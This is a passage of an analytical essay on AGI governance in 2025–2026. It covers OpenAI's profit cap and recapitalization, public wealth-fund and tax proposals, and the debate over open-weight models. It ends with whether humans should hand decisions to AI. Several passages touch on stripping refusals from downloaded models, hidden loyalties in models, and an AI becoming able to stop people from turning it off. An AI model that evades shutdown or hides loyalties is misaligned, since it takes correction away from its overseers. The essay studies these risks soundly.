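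If one company had an AI system far better than any other, its terms of use would work like Musk's decision, not Amodei's. The company's refusal would then be acceptable only if someone with a public mandate could overrule it. Amodei said this should be Congress. He did not say what Anthropic would do if Congress expressly authorized the surveillance he objects to, which he described as an abuse of the government's authority "even where it's technically legal". Altman has said that OpenAI would refuse even if Congress authorized it.

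## Sharing the benefits of AGI

Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from it. The dividend doesn't give residents any control over where oil companies drill. If an AGI company paid people in the same way, they would receive income from AGI without gaining control over it. A regulator who can block a model's release has some control over it but earns nothing from its sales.

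Most plans for sharing AGI's benefits involve sharing income or offering cheap access to the technology, which is closer to sharing income than to sharing control. OpenAI's profit cap was the most concrete, because OpenAI wrote it into its agreements with investors.

### What the profit cap was worth

TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only after $1 billion in returns. If the stake returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

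The recapitalization of October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares, 26% of the company at closing. To compare the two arrangements, suppose that this one stake were the whole company:

| Total returns | Nonprofit gets under the cap | Nonprofit gets with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.13 billion |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $0.26 billion |
| $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
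| $5 billion | $4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $50 billion | $49 billion | $13 billion |

More generally, suppose investors and employees can receive at most *C* in total and the company returns *V*. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. With the shares, it gets 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35*C*. The nonprofit gets more from the shares below that point and more under the cap above it.

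The cap would therefore have been most valuable to the nonprofit in the future OpenAI said it was preparing for. In 2019 OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Under the cap, the nonprofit would then have received nearly all of that value. It would now receive about a quarter, and less as OpenAI issues new shares. The nonprofit might recover some of the lost share through its warrant, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, according to PitchBook (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how much.

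The well-known cap of 100 times the original investment applied to OpenAI's first-round investors. OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each later investor, and Fortune (2019) noted that Microsoft was not part of the first round. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what is known about the later limits. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Microsoft's limit is not public, but at nine times the $13 billion it had invested by 2023, it would have been $117 billion, less than the roughly $135 billion its stake was worth when the recapitalization closed. OpenAI may therefore have abolished the cap just as it was about to limit the returns of Microsoft, its largest investor.

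The same post cites reports that the caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. A cap of nine times the investment would then reach about 22 times after five years and 56 times after ten. In the long run, such a cap would limit only investments that grew by more than 20% a year, a much weaker promise than most people remember.

The exchange can reasonably be defended. Under the cap, the nonprofit had to wait until investors' returns had reached their limits, but it can sell ordinary shares and spend the money now. A charity might sensibly accept a quarter of the wealth instead of nearly all of it if that made a payout more likely.

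The OpenAI Foundation has spent little so far. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, with no deadline. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that it approved $1 billion in grants over the most recent eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American requirement that private foundations spend roughly 5% of their assets each year. On its $167 billion in assets, that would be more than $8 billion a year.

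The slow start is partly excusable because the Foundation got its shares only in late October 2025 and most of its wealth exists on paper. But its directors alone decide what counts as benefiting humanity. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

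### The leaders' proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Does it bind the company? | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's tax on companies and land (2021) | Large companies and landowners | Congress | Only if Congress enacts it | Nothing |
| Altman's shares of computing power (2024) | Presumably the AI companies, or a government that buys from them | Left open | No | Free versions of ChatGPT, but no share that a user can sell |
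| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | Left open; later reports describe donated shares | Policymakers and AI companies together | No | Talks with the White House |
| Amodei's taxes and income support (2026) | AI companies or investors | Congress | Only if Congress enacts it | A policy framework from Anthropic, but no tax or payments |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | The seven co-founders | Each founder | No; it covers their own wealth | A public pledge, with no deadline in Amodei's account |
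| Musk's "universal high income" (2023) | Left open | Left open | No | Nothing |

Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, is the most detailed of these. He proposed taxing every company above a certain size at 2.5% of its market value each year, payable in shares, and taxing private land at the same rate. The proceeds would go to every adult citizen. He estimated that within a decade this could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year.

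A tax paid in shares could in principle give the public control as well as income. If the public kept every share it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. But ordinary shares would give it little power over OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, where control depends on special shares.

In May 2024 Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that, instead of cash, people might receive a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wanted to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". A slice of computing power would be more useful than money to someone with a good idea and no capital. But the recipient would depend on the supplier, which would still choose which model to offer, write the terms of use and decide when to retire the model. Even if OpenAI divided half its computing power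 equally among the public, it would still have as much as everyone else combined.

OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, returned to the idea of distributing money. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", a corporate tax on sustained returns from AI, and taxes related to automated labor. OpenAI admitted that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It did not specify tax rates or how to finance the fund.

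In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) put the possible donation at 1% to 5% and reported that OpenAI had discussed it with White House officials for more than a year.

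Five percent of OpenAI, at its valuation of $852 billion, is about $43 billion, or $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund holding that stake paid out 4% a year, each American would get $5 a year. Amodei imagines that AI companies, chipmakers and businesses built on AI might one day be worth a total of $30 trillion. At the same payout rate, a 5% stake in them would pay each American about $176 a year. According to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something closer to that scale, a levy of 50% of AI companies' shares. OpenAI's part of the levy would be worth about $1,250 per American at its current valuation.

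Issuing new shares to the government would also dilute the Foundation's stake, so about a quarter of the donation to Americans would come from a nonprofit that exists to benefit all of humanity.

Amodei is clearer about who should pay. In January he called for progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of these taxes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In his June essay he added wage insurance, which would pay $30,000 a year to someone who had to leave an $80,000 job for a $50,000 one. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider investment accounts for everyone, or a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains.

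He did not give amounts. A basic income of $10,000 for every American would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, more than the roughly $3 trillion in annual revenue he imagines for the whole AI industry. Even a tax that took all of that revenue would fall short. Most of the money would have to come from the rest of the economy, which he expects AI to make much larger.

In November 2023, Musk predicted to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would make goods and services so plentiful that people would have a universal high income rather than a basic one. He proposed no tax, fund or gift to pay for it. Abundance would lower prices, but people without wages would still need money to buy things.

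### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

The pledge by Anthropic's founders could be much larger than the donated stake at OpenAI. Each of the seven owns shares worth roughly $20 billion at the November offering price. If they all give away 80%, charities will receive about $110 billion and each founder will keep about $4 billion. Anthropic's staff have separately pledged shares worth billions, and the company has promised to match those donations.

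The pledge is generous, but the founders would keep their votes. Mark Zuckerberg tried something similar. In 2015 he and his wife promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, and the next year the company planned a new class of non-voting stock so he could give away the shares and keep a majority of the votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

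Altman and Musk have both signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Its organizers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract. Donors also decide which problems their money goes toward. For example, a founder could spend $16 billion on malaria, which may save many lives, and nothing on housing.

### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

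OpenAI published its industrial policy paper on the day the New Yorker investigation of Altman appeared, and many readers doubted the company's motives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that changes this large would not happen by themselves and that the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, who had heard most of the ideas in Senate meetings two years earlier. She thought "real mechanisms to achieve them" were missing. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* expresses doubt that the industry's lobbyists would ever lobby for a four-day week or higher taxes.

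Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compared the paper with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. The bill included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, and OpenAI now recommended audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have objected to a state making these rules, or to the details. He was less fair in saying that OpenAI could introduce public input on how models should behave "tomorrow", since it had already run a small version in 2025.

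OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) already described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to challenge them or choose among them democratically. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000, and by June it had received more than 400 responses. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a finished bill, but not to Leicht, who wanted the industry to spend its political money on the agenda. The largest grant is 0.4% of the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future.

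Still, "nihilism" is too strong a word. OpenAI recommended auditing the most advanced models and adding safeguards so that "no individual or internal faction" could quietly use AI to concentrate power, including checks for hidden loyalties in models. That recommendation is about control, and OpenAI could follow it internally without waiting for Congress. The talks about a donated stake also suggest that the wealth fund was more than publicity.

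But a donated stake could weaken regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict of interest. If blocking a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with 5% would lose about $4 billion, and officials would have to explain smaller dividends to voters. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Salvaggio makes a similar point about citizens, who would all become investors in the industry. People who receive a little income from AI companies might be less willing to use the control they already have through their governments.

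### Does prosperity make concentrated control acceptable?

Altman and Pachocki do not argue that sharing the income is enough. They reject a future in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside", so they object to concentrated control as well as concentrated income. A plan that shares only the income relies on something like the argument that most people want security, health and time with their families more than a vote on how to train a model, so if AGI gives them those things, it matters little who runs it.

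People already depend on companies they don't control for food and medicine, and few mind. A family might well give up a say over AGI for ten times its present income, and it would be patronizing to call that a mistake.

The problem is that the family has to keep receiving the money after giving up its power to insist on it. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the state's dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis. Two years later, Alaskans elected a successor who had promised to raise it. People who received a dividend from a company that no one could overrule would not be able to respond to a cut by electing someone else.

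This problem would grow if, as Amodei fears, the economy no longer needed people's work. People could no longer strike, and a government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to please the companies than the voters. Some oil states are already close to this, with citizens who receive generous benefits but have little say in government. Many of those citizens live well, but only as long as the oil sells and the ruler wants to share the revenue.

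Large fortunes could also buy political control even if nobody was poor, because a basic income would not give other people the means to compete. Amodei thinks trillion-dollar fortunes are possible. Someone with $1 trillion could spend 100 times the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races and use less than 1% of the money.

Income also cannot compensate people for every decision a controller might make. If a badly tested model made a pandemic possible, a dividend would not help the people who died in it. An American fund would also pay nothing to people in Kenya or Bangladesh, who would face the same risk.

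The argument from prosperity is therefore strongest where the recipients can enforce their claim, and the plans differ considerably on this. A tax is fairly secure once a legislature has passed it, because a company cannot repeal it alone. The Foundation's shares already belong to a charity that two attorneys general supervise. A founder's pledge depends on the founder keeping it, and a forecast of universal high income creates no claim that anyone could enforce.

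A public fund could also have some control over the companies whose shares it holds. Norway's oil fund voted against Musk's pay plan at Tesla in November 2025, but it held only about 1% of the company, and the plan passed. But a company can give a small owner far more power than its stake would bring, as OpenAI's Class N stock shows. A company that donated 5% of its equity to the public could attach a right to appoint a director, or to veto the release of a model that government testers had found dangerous. The reports of OpenAI's proposed donation mention no such right.

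## Open weights as a safeguard against concentrated control

A company that pays the public a dividend, or gives it a few shares, still keeps its AI model to itself. It could instead give people the model, by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Supporters argue that this protects people from concentrated power:

1. If only a few companies can run the best models, those companies gain power over everyone who needs them.
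2. Once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can take back all the copies.
3. Releasing weights therefore spreads power, and no one can reverse this later.

Zuckerberg is the executive most closely associated with this argument, though his own policy has changed several times.

### Zuckerberg's letters and Meta's models

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its strongest model, and Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also had a business reason to avoid depending on a rival's AI, since Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for phones. He wrote that openness would not hurt Meta's revenue, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

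Zuckerberg had already made his support for open weights conditional in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that release became irresponsible. He stated this reservation more prominently in Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that he wanted to share the benefits "as broadly as possible" but that the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be about to scale back its releases.

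In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights closed, as *Life After Llama* reports. Zuckerberg said Meta would release open Muse models later. By August Meta was charging developers to use Muse Spark 1.2, which was also closed at first, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Selling access to models had become part of Meta's business, so one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for openness no longer applied.

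Zuckerberg nevertheless returned to the argument in the Wall Street Journal on July 28 (*The AI Future Is for Everyone*, 2026) and in a much longer essay for Meta on August 10, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to end up "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

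The essay included a promise to resume releasing "some" open models "soon". Meta did so, opening a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on October 15, but it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Meta generally keeps its best technology closed for security and performance reasons.

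Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The contrast is slightly unfair, because Zuckerberg's worst case is a laboratory that shares its model with nobody, and a company can let people use a model without publishing its weights. But people who use a closed model need its owner's permission, which is the kind of dependence Zuckerberg complained about in 2024.

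### Huang and the industry letter

On July 24, 2026, Huang promoted an open letter in his first post on X. He wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Noqta. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, a very capable model whose weights it planned to release. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

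In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open models create competition, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also argue that customers can avoid depending on one supplier, and that a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Twenty-five organizations signed at first, and most had something to gain:

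| Original signatories | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell Technologies | Sales of chips and servers to everyone who runs a model |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Freedom to release their own models |
| Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Telnyx, Replit, Perplexity | Cheaper models to build into their products or host for customers |
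| Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | More use of the open platforms and software they support |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they invest in |
| American Innovators Network, Arena, Mariana Minerals | Varied; respectively an advocacy group, a company that ranks models and a mining company |

By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The letter doesn't commit signatories to releasing anything, so companies with closed models could support it without changing their plans.

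### Releases by OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's founders never fully agreed with the argument. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." In the same message, Sutskever explained that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and did not require OpenAI to share its science.

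OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its main language models closed for almost six years. In January 2025, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had impressed the industry, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August it released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two days before it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

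Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after he first sued OpenAI, and announced a better version later that month. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about six weeks after Grok 4 came out. Both companies have mostly released the weights of models they no longer needed to sell.

OpenAI has also been on both sides of the public argument. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI signed the industry letter within about two weeks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to keep the advantages of openness while building an emergency brake for the most advanced models.

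### What a person gets by downloading Kimi K3

*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that its own model, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3 would need at least three of these computers just to hold its weights. A small company could afford them, and most other users could rent a server.

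Someone with a copy of K3 can run it without Moonshot's help. This became useful three days after Moonshot unveiled the model, when demand overwhelmed the company's computers and it stopped accepting new subscribers. The owner of a copy can also modify it, for example by training it further on a hospital's records or removing its refusals of dangerous requests. The copy will keep working even if Moonshot raises its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from Beijing to shut down.

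The best evidence for Zuckerberg's argument is from June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models. A French company that had built its business on one of those models could only wait. If it had run downloaded weights on its own servers, neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched them off.

The law can still limit what people do with their copies. Muse Spark Open has a custom license with some commercial restrictions, and a government can ban companies from using a foreign model. Businesses would probably obey such a ban even though criminals would not, so it might take the model away from many of the people supporters of open weights want to help.

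A copy of K3 does not give its owner the data and computing power that Moonshot used to train it. A skilled team can improve K3, but training a better model from scratch takes far more chips than running K3. Those chips are also concentrated. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and about 18% to all other countries.

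Owning a copy of K3 also gives no influence over Moonshot. In October the company launched a successor, K3.1 Pro, as a paid service and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It kept that promise, but if it had changed its mind, people with copies of K3 could not have forced it to publish them.

The shortage of computing power also weakens Zuckerberg's lawyer example. Suppose everyone can download the same superintelligent lawyer, but one person can run only a single copy while a large company can run 10,000. The company's copies can read every relevant case and rehearse every line of questioning before the trial. The contest may be fairer than one between a superintelligent lawyer and an ordinary one, but it is still unequal.

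Zuckerberg relies on this effect elsewhere in his essay. He expects police and armies to defeat criminals who have the same models, because the defenders will have more computing power and can "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, large companies will have an advantage over ordinary people. His solution is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing power and devote most of it to individuals' goals. This might work, but those individuals would again depend on the companies' goodwill.

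### How far behind open models are

A released model is a better safeguard if it is nearly as good as the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3, 2026, was 93 days behind.

Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Raschka measured the gap as the number of days since it had done so. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best closed model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

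The gap has not steadily narrowed. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

The result also depends on what the benchmark measures. On a different Artificial Analysis index in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. But in cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons over several years are even harder, because people design each benchmark around tasks that are difficult for models at the time.

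Raschka counted only models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its Astra model had produced advances on ten major mathematical problems. The gap between what the public can download and what a laboratory's staff can use is therefore probably longer than 93 days, and nobody outside the laboratory can measure it.

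The importance of a three-month lead over open models depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubled every year, the leading company's model would be about 19% more capable, and most people using an open model would hardly notice the difference. If AI systems began to improve themselves and capability doubled every month, the company's model would be eight times as capable as the open one. Open weights would then be a weak safeguard when concentrated control was most dangerous.

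Open models may also depend on the closed models they are meant to compete with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. Amodei argues that this is how Chinese companies stay within a few months of the leaders. If he is right, American companies could widen the gap by hiding their best models or making them harder to copy. Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal way to build on existing work.

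### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the letter on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that they widen access and increase competition, at least for some uses. He still most feared an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He thought China might train its most dangerous model in secret for its army.

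Amodei objected to open weights because of misuse. A company that runs a closed model can notice that a customer is trying to make a virus, refuse to help and close the account. A developer that has released its weights can do none of this, and he pointed out that the weights "cannot be withdrawn". He and Zuckerberg both start from the fact that released copies are permanent, which prevents governments and companies from taking a useful tool away from the public but also prevents anyone from taking a dangerous one away from a terrorist.

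The letter's signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. Amodei doubts that access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a whole population would take years.

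Openness is easier to defend in cybersecurity, because a software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its users within days. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems after a security incident. But Bogaart and colleagues report that an open model also built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long supported open models, asked whether he had been wrong about the danger. He thought the rush to fix the flaws looked like "the system working" (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

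On biology, Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful substances for decades and have rarely done so. He says he would adjust Meta's approach if harmful examples appeared. Waiting for harm to appear is reasonable for a closed model, which a company can restrict afterwards, but it doesn't suit open weights. The company could only hold back its next model, and everyone who had downloaded the last one would still have it.

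Amodei proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Supporters of open weights reply that restrictions leave control with the companies and officials who decide which models are too dangerous for the public, and who will usually keep access for themselves. People can also steal closed models, so secrecy may not keep dangerous abilities from attackers.

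The restrictions would probably affect open models more, even if the same rules applied to everyone. Suppose an open model and a closed model both contain too much knowledge about viruses. The closed model's developer can add a filter, monitor its customers and release the model. The open model's developer has to remove the knowledge from the model itself, in a way that users can't undo, or give up the release. Two of Amodei's measures would also make it harder for Chinese companies to build strong models, and the best open models come from China. He acknowledges that chip controls would limit models "out of reach of US law".

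Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree less than their public statements suggest. Zuckerberg keeps his best model closed, and Amodei welcomes most open ones. They differ mainly on when to act: Amodei wants evidence of safety before a release, while Zuckerberg would wait for evidence of harm. Amodei has the better case for abilities that could kill a great many people through a single mistake, because nobody can correct that mistake afterward. For most other abilities, waiting for evidence of harm is probably better than letting a few companies and officials decide in advance.

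A short delay between closed and open models may make open releases safer. If closed models reach a dangerous ability three months earlier, their developers have three months to find out how people misuse it and warn everyone else. Zuckerberg, however, would like the gap to be as short as possible.

### Who gains from openness and who loses

Huang sells chips, so he gains if thousands of organizations run their own models. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so a market with only a few large buyers would be risky for him. Microsoft and Amazon can rent servers to people who use open models. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, according to PPC Land, which also found that the word "advertising" never appears in Zuckerberg's essay. That income lets Meta give away or sell cheaply what its rivals need to sell at a profit.

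The companies with closed models have the opposite interest. Moonshot charged half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, and once the weights were public, other companies could offer K3.1 Pro for even less. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that models will become a commodity, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all missing from the letter at first, would gain most from a crackdown. Forkast repeats the worry that mandatory testing would favor established companies. However, Amodei would exempt less capable models and says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition.

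These interests are good reasons to check what each side claims, but they don't show that either is wrong. Anyone can check, for example, whether K3 runs without Moonshot's permission, or whether a developer can recall its weights. Huang and Amodei both have interests at stake, but they can't both be wrong about whether releasing a particular model makes people safer, so having an interest isn't enough to refute an argument.

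A speaker's interests matter more when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic and Meta both have a financial stake in the answer. Tests by people who don't profit from either answer would be much better evidence.

### What Meta's record shows

Releasing a model's weights is one of the most credible commitments any of these companies has made. Meta cannot undo the release of Llama 3.1 405B, anyone can verify it, and no court has to enforce it. A promise to release the next model is far weaker, because the company can still decide not to.

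In 2024 Meta released the weights of its strongest model, but by October 2026 it was releasing those of its second best. Wang explained that the most advanced models raise security concerns. This may be sincere, and it is consistent with what Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024, but the change also came as Meta began charging for access to its models. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, particularly as Meta had published no performance data for Muse Wonder, according to Kitson. Meta's record suggests that it supports open weights in general but will not release the weights of its best model.

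In August, Zuckerberg added a safeguard by giving Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model meets them. The directors can stop an unsafe release, but nothing he announced requires them to make Meta publish the weights of a safe model, and he can replace them because he holds a majority of the votes. He could commit more firmly by promising to publish each model's weights a fixed time after a better model replaces it, unless outside testers find a specific danger.

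Without such promises, the safeguard depends on at least one developer near the frontier still finding it worthwhile to give its models away. Moonshot has good commercial reasons to do so now, because its models can reach many more users on other companies' computers than on its own. Meta also had good commercial reasons in 2024, but it later changed course. If Moonshot did the same, existing copies of K3.1 Pro would keep working but fall further behind the best closed models each month.

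## Whether humans should hand decisions to AI

Boards, governments and open weights are all ways to settle which people control AI. But people might hand their decisions to superintelligence, and then nobody would control it. In November 2026 several executives argued publicly about whether that should happen. Most said it shouldn't, but they were often talking about very different degrees of handing over decisions.

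### Three degrees of delegation

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose which patients get intensive care beds. In the first year, doctors check its choices and overrule any they think are wrong. If the system does badly, the hospital turns it off and the doctors take over again. This is ordinary delegation, much like hiring an accountant.

Ten years later, the hospital has stopped training doctors to decide who gets a bed, and it admits twice as many patients. The director can still turn the system off, but patients would die while the staff relearned how to make those decisions. The director therefore has formal control of the beds but has lost effective control.

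Finally, suppose the legislature gives the system final authority over every intensive care bed in the country, and no later government can undo the decision. This is a permanent transfer of authority. It could also happen without a law, if the system became able to stop people from turning it off.

Many sensible decisions to delegate can add up to a dependence on AI that nobody chose. Altman said in November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's Dean Ball argued in August that people could be losing power even while they still voted, if AI meant that rulers no longer needed their cooperation. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

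Anthropic may already be fairly dependent on its own model. In June it said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it accepted, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). The figure for September was over 90%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, the share written by humans roughly halved in three months. Anthropic's engineers could go back to writing code themselves, but the company would quickly fall behind any rival that kept using AI.

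### The dispute of November 2026

The idea that people should give AI control of society was by then called "handoverism". The essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that a handoverist still puts human interests first, but thinks that AI systems in positions of power might serve them best. The AI would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably had the goals people intended.

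Ball attacked a related belief in a lecture at Harvard in October, which he adapted for OpenAI's blog on November 18, noting that the views were his own (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*). He said the industry had largely accepted that AI would come to run companies and governments, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they thought it good. He told the audience he despised this consensus. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that its believers had already been wrong about the speed of change, since they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago.

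That is a good reason to doubt their timetable, but it is weaker evidence about where things will end up. Employment figures also don't show who makes the decisions, because people can keep their jobs while following an AI system's instructions. Ball accepted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to beat companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

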